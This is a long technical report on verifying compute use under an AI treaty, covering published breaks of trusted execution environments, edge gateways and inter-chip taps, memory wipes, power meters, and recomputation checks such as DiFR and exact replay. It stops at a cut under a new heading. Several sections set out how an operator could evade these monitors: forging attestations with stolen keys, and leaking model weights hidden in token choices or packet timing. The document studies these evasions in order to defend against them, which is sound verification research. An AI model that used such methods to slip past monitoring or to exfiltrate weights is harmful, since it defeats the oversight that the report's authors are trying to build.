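An operator with something to hide could switch off Nvidia's monitoring software, or it could attack the chip's protected area, the trusted execution environment (TEE). Researchers have tested commercial TEEs for about ten years and have broken all the main ones at least once. Most of these tests were on server processors from Intel and AMD, but they matter for accelerators too, because Nvidia's confidential-computing mode relies on a TEE in the server's main processor.

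### From SGX to the accelerator

Intel introduced Software Guard Extensions (SGX) in 2015, which sets aside a small area of memory, called an enclave, for sensitive code. The original design partly accounted for attackers with physical access. According to *SGX-Bomb*, the processor encrypted everything it sent to the enclave's memory and checked it for tampering.

Researchers have broken into Intel's SGX enclaves through software. Foreshadow (2018) read data out of enclaves, including the keys that SGX machines use to sign attestations. Plundervolt (2019) changed the processor's voltage through a software control, causing errors inside the enclave that revealed cryptographic keys. Intel issued updates to counter both attacks.

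Cloud customers then wanted to protect whole virtual machines, which AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX do, but this takes far more encrypted memory. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel accepted weaker encryption when it moved SGX to servers, in order to raise the memory limit from 512 MB to 1 TB. The same data at the same address now always looks the same when encrypted, so someone watching the memory can recognise repeats. Server TEEs also lost the guarantee that the processor would detect data that an attacker had altered or replaced with an older copy. Most of the physical attacks since 2024 exploit one of these weaknesses.

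Nvidia brought confidential computing to accelerators with the H100, which shipped in 2023 according to a timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk. Nvidia's system therefore has a short security record. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), a study by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, found that the system is complex and adds new protections to older components. Nvidia distributes parts of it only as binary files, without readable source code. Outsiders find such a system hard to judge, so a small number of published attacks is weak evidence that it is secure.

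### The main published breaks

In the table, "host software" means the operating system and the hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines). The machine's owner controls both.

| Attack | Product | Access needed | Equipment cost | Loss | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow, August 2018 | Intel SGX | Software | None | Data and signing keys | Updates |
| Plundervolt, December 2019 | Intel SGX | Host software | None | Keys inside the enclave | Updates |
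| CacheWarp, November 2023 | AMD SEV-SNP | Host software | None | Integrity of the virtual machine | Update |
| BadRAM, December 2024 | AMD SEV-SNP | Physical, or in some cases software | About $10 | Integrity of the virtual machine and its attestation | Update |
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Physical | About $50 | Data and integrity | Out of scope |
| WireTap, October 2025 | Intel SGX | Physical | Up to $1,000 | Signing key | Out of scope |
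| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Physical and host software | Under $1,000 | Intel signing key; data on AMD | Out of scope |
| StackWarp, January 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Host software | None | Control of the virtual machine | Update |
| BadFuse, May 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP (first generation) | Host software and firmware | None | The secret from which the chip derives its signing keys | Security brief on the flaw that gave entry |
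| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Brief physical access and host software | Under $200 | Assurance that data in memory is current | Both vendors had already excluded physical attacks |
| Mior and Skyfall, November 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Host software; Mior also needs the BIOS | None | Data; with Mior, also integrity and attestation | Updates, some still to come |

The figure for BadRAM comes from SecurityWeek. Keysight (2025), a test equipment maker, gives the range of $50 to $1,000 for Battering RAM and WireTap. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* gives the cost of DDRop.

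Other 2026 results are just as serious. *Staleus* (2026) describes how a malicious host could read and write anywhere inside an AMD virtual machine that had passed attestation. Another attack on AMD, Fabricked, could also forge the attestation reports. It needed no physical access and worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware. Most of the attacks on the 2026 list target AMD, but this may only be because more researchers were studying it.

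### What vendors fix and what they exclude

Vendors usually fix flaws that an attacker can exploit through software. For BadRAM, AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* announced new firmware for two generations of processors. AMD also added a flag to the attestation report so that a remote customer can tell whether a machine has completed the new check. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers who found the flaw confirmed that the update works.

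Fixes can be slow to arrive. AMD's first firmware against Mior is dated 12 August 2026, but The Hacker News reported in November that server makers would not get the accompanying platform firmware until December. The server makers would then have to pass it on to their customers.

Vendors usually exclude physical attacks from their threat models, which set out the attackers a product should withstand. In its response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel says its memory encryption gives limited secrecy against someone with physical access and no protection against altered or replayed data. It had published these limits in 2021, and it does not plan to list the attacks in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The TEE.fail attack extended WireTap to newer processors and memory, but Intel's statement on it, *TEE.fail* (2025), left the company's position unchanged. In *Compromising Trusted Execution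 Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD likewise says it plans no mitigation.

Physical attacks can cost much less than they once appeared to. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) describes how monitoring the connection between processor and memory revealed which addresses a program used. Chuang and colleagues cite a cost of about $170,000 for such a setup. They built their own from second-hand equipment for under $1,000 and used it to extract keys.

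An attack outside the threat model may still be fixable. In August 2026 AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) described a physical attack on the small security processor inside its server chips. AMD considered the attack out of scope but had been releasing fixes since November 2025. Intel's newer Xeon processors have an optional integrity check that gives some protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update could change how existing processors encrypt memory. If a treaty relied on those processors, its parties would have to accept the weakness or replace them.

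### When the owner is the suspect

Ignoring physical attacks is fairly reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a TEE separates three roles: the cloud provider runs the chip, the chipmaker secures it, and the customer controls the data. The provider keeps its facilities locked, has a reputation to protect, and usually has little to gain from tampering with a customer's job.

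In a treaty inspection, the state that runs the chip and controls the data also gains most from a false report. Its engineers can open any server unless someone stops them. The attacker who matters most to the verifier is therefore one with physical access, whom vendors exclude from their threat models. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against physical attack, possibly by states, among the unsolved research problems.

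Some blockchain networks already have this problem. Anyone can join with a machine that passes attestation, wherever it is, and the machine's owner may have a financial reason to cheat. Chuang and colleagues tested BuilderNet, which uses TDX to assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions. They showed that a malicious operator could extract its secrets and trade ahead of other users for profit without being noticed. On Secret Network, which promises confidential transactions, they used a key from one machine to obtain the master key shared by all the network's validators.

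Since then, several such networks have begun to check that machines are in a known data centre or that their processors are on an approved list. In effect, they have gone back to relying on physical security. Intel similarly advises anyone who relies on a TEE to find out how well its owner protects the building.

### The damage from one stolen key

A valid signature on an attestation proves only that someone had the key. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from an Intel processor and could then sign any report on any machine, without a TEE. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, one of their forged reports contained nonsensical measurements and still passed verification at Intel's highest level of trust.

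The researchers also passed Nvidia's attestation while running GPU jobs with no protection. They did not have to extract a key from the Nvidia chip, because they could present another computer's attestation as their own. A weakness in the processor next to an accelerator can therefore make the accelerator's attestation fail.

The damage from a stolen key depends on what the verifier checks. Suppose a state declares 8,000 accelerators, eight to a server. If the verifier only checks that each server's report traces back to Intel, the state could use one stolen key to sign reports for all 1,000 servers. If the verifier has a list of approved processors and accepts only one server per key, the state would have to steal at least 1,000 keys.

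Even attacking 1,000 servers individually may be feasible. According to the forum post, the attack takes about 15 minutes per server, so 1,000 would take around 250 hours with one set of equipment, plus the time to open and reassemble the machines. Ansari's argument that attacking thousands of chips one by one is implausibly expensive was about attacks that edit or probe a chip's circuits. TEE.fail's equipment sits between a memory module and its slot, so the state could probably remove it afterwards and leave no mark on the processor for inspectors to find.

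A theft can also cast doubt on old reports. Reports made before the theft are genuine, but a verifier who doesn't know when it happened can't identify them.

AMD tried to limit the damage from stolen keys by making them replaceable. Each of its earlier processors had one permanent signing key, so updates didn't help once someone had stolen it. SEV-SNP derives a new key for each firmware version from a secret "root seed" inside the chip. In simplified form, the processor hashes the seed 255 − *v* times for version *v*, so it uses 155 hashes for version 100 and 154 for version 101. Anyone with the value for version 101 can hash it once more to get the value for version 100, but nobody can reverse the hash to get a later version's value. A thief with the key for version 100 therefore can't sign as version 101, and customers can require the newer version.

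This protection fails if someone obtains the seed. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used software alone to extract the seed from Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. Whoever has the seed can compute the key for every version, including ones AMD has not yet released. An update can't restore trust in that chip's signatures, because the seed stays the same.

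### How far guards and inspections help

Supporters of verification can reply that a treaty need not depend so heavily on any one chip. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes continuously monitoring who enters a data centre and which devices they touch, and inspecting randomly chosen equipment. Several simple devices from different supply chains would also repeat the same calculation and compare results. A covert adversary, meaning one that fears being caught, would have to get past all these checks on every attempt.

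Guards would probably stop most of the physical attacks in the table. Battering RAM, WireTap, TEE.fail and DDRop all require someone to open a server and insert a small circuit board, which is hard to do under observation. Locked or inspected memory modules would help against BadRAM.

But guards can't prevent keys from being stolen before they arrive. A state might own its servers for two years before signing a treaty, and could quietly extract their keys during that time. Guards at declared sites also can't protect machines elsewhere. The verifier would need to list the approved processors and replace their keys once the guards were in place.

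Six of the eleven rows in the table describe attacks that need only software. Guards help very little against these attacks, because the state's own staff administer the servers every day and an attack on the hypervisor looks much the same to a guard as routine maintenance. Inspectors who take the server apart may find nothing wrong with it.

Fear of detection is a weaker deterrent here too, because an attack like Fabricked works every time. The draft acknowledges that a state could practise in secret on copies of the verification equipment and use only the attacks that proved reliable, but argues that the state would still have to defeat every layer at once.

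That reply is convincing only if the other layers don't rely on the broken chip. A network tap on a cable outside the server would still record a hash of the traffic even if someone forged the server's attestations, and recomputation could then show that the traffic did not come from the declared job. Independent devices therefore address much of the problem with TEE security, but the verifier then relies less on the TEE and more on equipment with a much shorter public record of attacks.

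False alarms are another problem. The draft notes that a hash might fail to match because of cheating, a bug or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit in memory. Outdated firmware is just as ambiguous, because an honest operator waiting for AMD's December fix for Mior would have looked the same as a dishonest one who welcomed the delay.

### What treaty hardware would need

The security parts of treaty hardware should have open designs. AMD doesn't publicly document how it protects the root seed, so Shen and Qin had to reverse-engineer the chip to find the flaw. With an open design, experts from both states could have looked for the flaw before either state relied on the chip. Ansari points to two open designs for the part of a chip that anchors its security, OpenTitan and Caliptra. Baker and colleagues call for open and thoroughly vetted designs for secure boot and confidential computing. They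 also want a way to scan a finished chip and check that it matches its published design, since a factory could add a backdoor.

Openness about a security feature's limits is not enough to ensure that companies use it safely. Intel described the limits of its server memory encryption in 2021, but four years later companies were still relying on it where those limits mattered.

Every key, including the root key, should be replaceable. AMD lets cloud providers install their own signing keys, but the processor's existing key protects their delivery, so the new keys are no more secure than that one. A treaty device could instead hold its root key in a small removable module. If that key were compromised, inspectors from both sides could replace the module together and destroy the old one.

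The parties also need to agree in advance which attestations still count after a break, how long each state has to update, and what replaces the broken mechanism until then. For example, inspectors could visit more often, or the state could power off the affected machines. If a separate device has been recording hashes, the verifier can also recheck the work from the period in doubt. For unexplained failures, the draft suggests that the parties agree on steps of increasing disclosure and investigation, which must end in a finding of either technical error or malice.

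No treaty clause should depend on one vendor's chip. If four monitors each have an independent 50 per cent chance of detecting an illegal run, the chance that at least one detects it is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 per cent. If three of them use the same chip and one flaw disables all three, the chance falls to 50 per cent. Buying from several vendors doesn't guarantee independence. In the TEE.fail attack, breaking Intel's processor was enough to make Nvidia's attestation worthless. The verifier should therefore be able to check each device without relying on any of the others.

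## Devices that can be added to existing data centres

Network taps, power meters and memory tests all work from outside the chip, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the accelerator's maker. They would also work on the millions of accelerators that companies already own. None of them is ready for a treaty, although vendors have sold some of the parts for years. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp the traffic on its trading network, where some traders have an incentive to hide their activity. The exchange can trust these taps because they are its own, but a treaty would require a state to let a rival's device read its most valuable secrets.

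### A gateway at the edge

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Naci Cankaya and four colleagues propose the Secure Gateway Device, which would hash all data entering or leaving a data centre.

Answering users' questions creates little traffic at a data centre's edge. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that 256 accelerators doing this work send out less than 1 gigabit a second, and 200,000 accelerators about 600 gigabits a second. A single cable at the edge typically carries 100 gigabits a second. The estimate covers only answers to users, and how much other traffic a real data centre has is still an open question.

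The device first captures the traffic just inside the point where the data centre removes the encryption used on the public internet. If the data centre also encrypts its internal traffic, the device records the encrypted version, and the state keeps the keys for a later audit. Cankaya points out that this fails under confidential computing if the keys never leave a trusted execution environment, because then even the operator can't supply them.

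The device then rewrites parts of each packet's header, the label that tells the network where to send it. A computer can freely choose some of the numbers in a header, and a state could use those choices to smuggle out data. A machine that opens a connection usually picks one of about 28,000 port numbers, so each choice can carry almost 15 bits. At 1,000 connections a second, that is about 160 MB a day. The device replaces the port number and keeps a table of the changes so that replies still arrive.

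The two sides choose the new numbers together. If the numbers were predictable, outsiders could hijack connections, and if one side chose them alone, it could hide a message in them. Each side commits to a random number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, writing 1 where their bits differ and 0 where they match. For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101. The device also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets can carry messages too.

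The next step is hashing, and the number of packets in each hash affects whether a verifier can work out what the model wrote. A language model produces its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and may send only one per packet. If each packet were hashed separately, a verifier could hash every possible packet in advance, since a model's vocabulary is about 200,000 tokens, and look up the answer. Hashing 100 packets together prevents this because there are far too many possible combinations to hash in advance.

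The hashes travel to the verifier along an optical fibre with a splitter, a piece of glass that divides the light between two fibres, so the state gets an exact copy of what the verifier gets. The state can repeat the hashing on its own records to check whether the device has sent anything else. Its equipment also re-times the signal, in case the verifier's processor has encoded a message in the timing. Another splitter lets the verifier check that the hashes came through unchanged. Each side has to trust only its own processors and some simple optical parts that both can inspect.

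### From specification to demonstrator

So far this is a design specification. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in Python at about 39 megabits a second, less than 1/2,000 of what one edge cable carries, and they say the design still needs testing. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with parts costing less than labour.

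The demonstration would need one server to run a model, one gateway and one server for checking. The gateway would use a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. This makes sabotage at the factory harder, because nobody there knows what the circuits will be. The estimate is plausible for a demonstration, since similar hardware is already on sale. A device fit for a treaty would take longer, because a red team would have to attack it and engineers would have to fix any flaws the team found.

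The header-rewriting component has the best track record so far. In 2020 Xing, Kang and Chen presented NetWarden, a commercial network switch they reprogrammed to remove hidden messages from headers and timing. According to Cankaya and colleagues, it handled 100 gigabits a second and tracked 200,000 connections at once. But earlier devices of this kind were designed for a single owner who trusts them. According to the system overview, a treaty would probably need these functions implemented on an FPGA. Nobody had built that version when the draft appeared, and the draft lists this among the engineering problems most ready to start.

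The gateway as a whole is at about technology readiness level (TRL) 2 or 3 on the nine-level scale, even though some of its components are at TRL 9.

### What could still leak out

The biggest leak that Cankaya and colleagues identify is in the model's answers. When a checker reruns a model, tiny rounding differences sometimes change the next token, so the checker has to tolerate small mismatches. A state could encode data in its choice among the tolerated tokens, at about 0.1 bits per token. If 200,000 accelerators each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the state could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which every accelerator is busy and the state controls every answer. To close the leak, the checker would have to reproduce the computation exactly.

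In April 2026 Cankaya estimated that a well-guarded edge leaks about 100 bits a second, 400,000 times less than the higher estimate. Cankaya presumably assumes that somebody has already closed the leak in the answers. Neither estimate comes from measurements at a real data centre, so measuring the leakage at one would be a useful experiment.

Edge taps also don't prevent hidden computing. They only make it hard to get the results out, and some results are very short. A state that uses its accelerators to test whether a weapon design works may need to smuggle out only one bit.

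The gateway is also useless if data can leave another way, such as through a radio transmitter or a signal on the power line. The system overview suggests jamming radio signals and filtering the power supply. Shielded rooms for state secrets already exist, but according to the draft they are unsuitable for rapid installation at many data centres. Its target is to keep hidden channels below a few kilobits a second, since blocking them completely is much harder.

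### Taps between the chips

Taps inside the data centre could detect hidden work while it runs. The table uses Cankaya's assessment of four possible places for a tap.

| Place | What a tap could see | How much it could record | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the data centre | Instructions, questions and answers | Everything | Messages hidden in permitted traffic |
| Network to the storage machines | Training data and saved copies of models | Probably a hash of everything | Too little light after splitting |
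| Optical links between groups of accelerators | Intermediate results of training | Random samples | Too little light; work that stays inside one group |
| Copper links inside a rack | Exchanges between closely linked accelerators | Samples, if the vendor helps | Nobody can split a copper signal passively |

Accelerators exchange so much data that a verifier could record only samples of it. Any delay in this exchange slows down the work, so a device that receives and retransmits every signal is unattractive. A passive splitter adds no noticeable delay, but it diverts some of the light from the receiver.

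Diverting light from these links to a tap is a problem because the links are so fast. They run at 53 to 112 gigabaud (billion symbols a second), and each symbol encodes two bits as one of four brightness levels. A splitter that diverts half the light also halves the gaps between the levels, so the receiver may confuse them. Diverting only a tenth of the light has little effect on the live link but gives the tap a very faint signal. An amplifier would brighten that signal but add noise.

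If passive splitting works at these speeds, verifiers could fit taps between chips quickly and in large numbers. Otherwise, operators would have to replace optical parts or accept the delay, and verifiers might be limited to taps at the edge. The hardware engineering firm Amodo Design is studying whether passive splitting works under realistic conditions.

Even a good result wouldn't cover every link. Some data centres use multimode fibre, a cheaper kind for short distances, and no suitable amplifier exists for its signals, though operators are gradually moving away from it. Copper is a growing problem because manufacturers are connecting more accelerators with it. Cankaya expects a tap for copper links to need help from a chip or switch vendor and at least a year before manufacturing could start. More than 9,000 of Google's TPUs can work as one group, so a whole frontier training run could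 finish without any data crossing a tap between groups.

A simpler device measures only how much data moves between servers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested this on two servers with two Nvidia A100s each. Training sent 2 to 3 GB a second between the servers, while answering text questions averaged about 10 kB a second and generating images reached about 700 kB a second. They suggest a cap of 1 MB a second, although loading a model at the start briefly exceeds it.

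Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried to evade the cap with DiLoCo, a training method in which each server works alone and only occasionally shares its results. This cut total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. They conclude that the cap still works against DiLoCo, but the margin is much smaller. At 1 MB a second, sending 10 TB takes about 116 days, while 100 GB takes about 28 hours.

The experiment was small, and the monitoring program ran on the operator's own servers, where a dishonest operator could alter it. The next test should therefore enforce the limit in hardware that the operator doesn't control. Amodo has already prototyped a limit on single trays of accelerators, using network cards with their own processors.

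### Power meters and other sensors

Power meters are easy to install and reveal very little about a state's secrets, but they also reveal little about what its chips are computing. For example, a state could claim that it answered users' questions one at a time when it actually answered them in batches, which takes less energy per answer. It could then use the energy it saved for a hidden training run, and the meter would still show the expected total.

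Combining power with other readings makes this harder. The system overview describes a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which Anthropic's Claude used records of power, temperature, memory and chip use to judge whether a job was training and how large the model was. However, most of these records come from the prover's own machines, which weakens the method.

A suitable test of an external meter would have the operator hide training runs of different sizes among declared work on one rack, while the verifier tries to find them using only the meter's readings. This would show how large a hidden run has to be before the verifier notices it. Amodo's projects include power analysis.

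To protect the taps, the verifier could install other analog sensors that detect unusual radio signals or sound from the servers, which might carry data past the gateway. The sensors would send out only an alarm, to protect the state's secrets.

### Testing and wiping memory

A hidden job needs memory for its model and data. In a memory challenge, the verifier asks a machine for randomly chosen pieces of data that should be in its memory and times the reply. This could confirm that a declared model is present. The verifier could also have the machine fill its entire memory with random-looking numbers and then ask for some of them back. If the machine stored them all, it has erased what was there before and has no room for anything else.

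The state could cheat by storing only some of the numbers and recalculating the others on demand. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* prevents this by computing each number from earlier ones:

*L*(*n*) = *H*(*n*, *L*(*p*₁), …, *L*(*p*ₖ))

Here *L*(*n*) is the number for location *n*, *H* is a hash function, and *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are the earlier entries used to compute it. The verifier asks only for numbers that take many hashes to rebuild. In Amodo's tests of ordinary server memory, rebuilding one took at least 65,536 hashes, while the processor could do about 40,900 in the millisecond allowed for a reply. The minimum is only 1.6 times what the processor could do, so the verifier would need a harder puzzle and a longer wipe for a state with a faster processor.

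A millisecond is also long enough to fetch the number from another machine. According to the system overview, a server's own memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds and a neighbouring server's in one to two microseconds. A verifier with a precise enough clock should be able to detect this difference, but according to the draft there is no known demonstration over a data-centre network. Until this method works, the verifier has to wipe all connected machines at once or disconnect them from each other.

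Amodo first tested the method on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, and wiped more than 1,900 MB of its 2 GB of memory, as well as an attached disk. It then tested the method on server hardware with Nvidia H200s. From these measurements, it estimates that wiping a tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes without the disks; with them, it could take more than 24 hours. The 1 TB disk that Amodo tested was advertised at 4,000 MB a second but averaged only about 160 MiB. Amodo corrected its first published figures because they left out part of the security requirement, and the GB200 times are still extrapolations.

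Some memory will always be left unwiped, because the machine needs an operating system to carry out the wipe. Amodo thinks it can keep this below 1 GiB. That limit seems to apply to each machine, in which case 1,000 machines could together hold almost 1 TiB of hidden data, enough for a very large model. Amodo's next steps include writing to several disks in parallel and shrinking the unwiped remainder. It has not yet worked out how to wipe the memory in network switches.

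### Pilots on real racks

As of summer 2026, Amodo Design was also building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo and Ulyssean had each built physical prototypes of network taps earlier, according to Sarbakysh and Moskvin. If the taps and the recomputation work together, the combination would reach about TRL 4. Cankaya and colleagues expect that scaling up the gateway would then mostly require adding more of the same hardware, and that physical security and red-teaming would become the main challenge.

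Lucid Computing, a startup, is running a testbed for verification mechanisms on racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded red team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This arrangement is closer to what a treaty needs than a demonstration by a device's own developers. The red team could test the edge gateway by running an undeclared job inside the cluster and trying to get the result out.

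Much of the engineering for Amodo's approach is unfinished. *Fides*, an open-source test version of a packet-hashing tap, reports that Amodo graded 17 necessary pieces of work and found only four active. Most of the others were not started or not on track. The counts in *Fides* add up to 18, not 17, so the exact numbers may be wrong.

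## Checking declared work by recomputation and proof

A network tap gives the verifier a long list of hashes, and the design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* does not go beyond collecting them. To check whether the declared work matches the hashes, someone has to rerun it. Researchers have shown on fairly small models that this works for inference, which means using a finished model to answer questions. There is much less evidence that it works for training.

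### How many checks are enough

Rerunning everything could take about as much computing as the original work, so the verifier would rerun a random sample. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance that *k* random checks find at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) gives the example of a state that misreports 0.1 per cent of its records. A verifier who makes 3,200 checks has a 96 per cent chance of catching it. The size of the data centre hardly affects this, because a billion records need no more checks than a million records do. Rarer cheating needs more checks, and the verifier would have to make 32,000 to have the same chance of catching a state that misreports 0.01 per cent.

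The formula depends on several assumptions. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) assume for their sampling scheme that nobody can predict or influence which records the verifier will pick, and that a tamper-evident log holds every input and output. If a state knew which records would go unchecked, it would cheat only in those. Sampling would also miss any work that never entered the log.

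The formula also assumes that every check is correct. If a check recognises a false record only half the time, the chance of detecting the cheating in the example falls from 96 to 80 per cent. If checks also raised false alarms on 0.1 per cent of honest records, an honest state would fail about three of the 3,200 checks, roughly as many failures as cheating would add.

Finally, the checks must be independent. Cankaya's 3,200 records consist of 50 batches of 64 requests processed together. If the state falsified whole batches, the verifier would in effect have made only 50 checks, and the chance of catching 0.1 per cent misreporting would be about 5 per cent.

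### Why the same computation gives different numbers

Accelerators round numbers as they go, so the order of additions affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, it gets 100, because it rounds 100.4 back to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

An accelerator adds up thousands of products in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the batch size (how many requests it is handling at once), so the same calculation can give slightly different results. When a language model's scores for two possible next tokens are almost equal, a tiny difference can change which one it picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model received the same input 1,000 times, with random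 choice switched off, and gave 80 different answers.

Cankaya found that most of this variation isn't random. Under fixed conditions, standard software on rented Nvidia GPUs gave results that were identical to the last bit, even on different cards of the same type. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software let parallel processes add to a shared total in whatever order they finished. For everything else, a verifier could repeat the arithmetic exactly with a record of:

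- the type of chip
- the exact model weights, in the number format that the operator used
- how the operator split the model across chips
- the versions of all software, including any custom code
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes constantly, and logging it usually takes one whole number per step. The verifier also needs the input, the sampling settings and the seed, which is the number the software uses to generate its random choices.

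### Checks that tolerate small differences

DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", works even without a complete log. A language model gives each possible next token a score. Common sampling software then adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest total. A verifier who has the seed can recreate the noise. The verifier runs the question and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, which is faster than writing the answer again, and calculates for each token:

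δ = (highest total) − (total of the token in the declared answer)

If the verifier would have picked the same token, δ is zero. Rounding can cause a small δ when two tokens nearly tie, but a large δ suggests that the state ran something other than the work it declared. The verifier averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with averages from machines that ran the declared work.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, using Nvidia H200s and A100s. More than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. They then compressed the models to 4-bit numbers, a change that could free computing power for hidden work. With 300 tokens, DiFR scored above 0.999 out of 1 at distinguishing compressed models from honest ones, while keeping false alarms within 1 per cent. Subtler compression took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The results were weaker for Qwen3-30B-A3B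 when the honest machines included both types of GPU, and DiFR couldn't reliably detect a small change in temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are.

A second version compares compressed records of the model's internal values and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression of the model. But the operator has to save those records while the model runs, and they don't show whether the operator chose the tokens honestly.

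Most of these tests imitated mistakes or cost-cutting by a commercial provider. Rinberg and colleagues instead considered an attacker who leaks a stolen model by hiding it in the choice of words, which also worried the gateway's designers. They counted how many tokens the verifier would accept at each position, which limits how much an attacker can hide there. They tested four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real conversations. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they calculate that an attacker could use less than 0.5 per cent of the text's capacity for hidden data, so leaking a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. They report a false-positive rate below 1 per cent in their abstract, but 0.01 per cent in their list of contributions.

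Even the lower rate causes problems when monitoring is continuous. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) applied the earlier classifier to streams of 250 responses and raised an alarm at the first token classified as dangerous. At least 98 per cent of honest streams set off the alarm. Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine results over time, so this is only one way of using their method. But mismatches are common even in honest responses. Across four models, 0.4 to 1.75 per cent of tokens differed, and 41 to 87 per cent of honest responses contained at least one difference.

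Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues therefore combine evidence from many responses. Their score starts at 1, rises when suspicious mismatches are more frequent than in honest traffic, and triggers an alarm at 200. This keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 per cent, as long as the questions and software stay similar to those used for calibration. The method caught every simulated attacker who didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 responses, and never raised a false alarm.

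An attacker who knows the seed can make its changes look much more like rounding errors. This case matters most for a treaty, because a state that runs the servers would know the seed. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the new test detected none of these attacks within 250 responses, including one that leaked 0.03 bits per token. That rate would leak 1 TB in about eight days at the output assumed in the gateway's worst case. A verifier at such a site could check far more than 250 responses, but the experiment doesn't show whether that would be enough to detect the attack.

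These methods are at about TRL 4 for a treaty. The software components work together on real accelerators, but none of these studies tested the methods against a state trying to deceive the verifier.

### Repeating the computation exactly

Exact replay would rule out such leaks, because a single wrong bit would count as a failure. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates each rounding step of an Nvidia GPU, so the verifier doesn't need the same GPU. In tests on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, the program exactly matched four types of GPU on the feed-forward block, one of the model's two main parts. On the other, the attention block, it matched all 71 million intermediate values from a 4,000-token text.

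Exact replay can also expose hidden work, because secretly adding requests to a batch may change the rounding in the declared requests. However, some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and batch size made no difference when the model was reading inputs longer than about 4,000 tokens. The software for the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 models gives the same result at any batch size, which makes replay easier but removes the trace of hidden requests. Cankaya suggests that a treaty could require states to use software that leaves this trace.

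This is the work of one researcher, and TRL 3 seems a fair rating. The program covers only Nvidia chips and does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Most frontier models are of this kind. Several mixture-of-experts models gave identical results when Cankaya repeated runs on the same hardware, so supporting them is probably an engineering problem.

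Another way to get exact results is to avoid rounding differences. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic, and Verifiable Distributed Inference* (2026) describes software that calculates with whole numbers and produces identical bits on CPUs and GPUs. But its speed tests use a slow version of the same software as the baseline, so they don't show how much performance a state would lose by switching to it.

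### Why training is harder

All these results are for inference. Training also has a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model, and many accelerators then combine their adjustments. Cankaya points out that both steps can add numbers in an unpredictable order. Developers can choose software that keeps the order fixed, and DeepSeek already does so because it makes training more stable. Exact replay of training may therefore be possible, but Cankaya didn't test it.

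*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reports tests of approximate replay for training. When a different device repeated a segment of the training, the errors were small but grew with the segment's length. Shorter segments keep the errors down, but the state has to hash its work more often, which slows training. Small errors in honest training are encouraging, but they don't show how reliably a verifier would catch dishonest training, because the verifier has to allow some error and a state could try to hide changes within that allowance.

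Sampling also helps less with training, because a run might have only 1,000 stretches between saved copies of the model. If the state falsified one, the verifier would have to rerun 950 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. One false stretch could not hide a doubling of total compute, but it might be enough to train the model on a small set of prohibited data. Replay of training for treaty verification is at about TRL 2 or 3.

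### Machines that check each other

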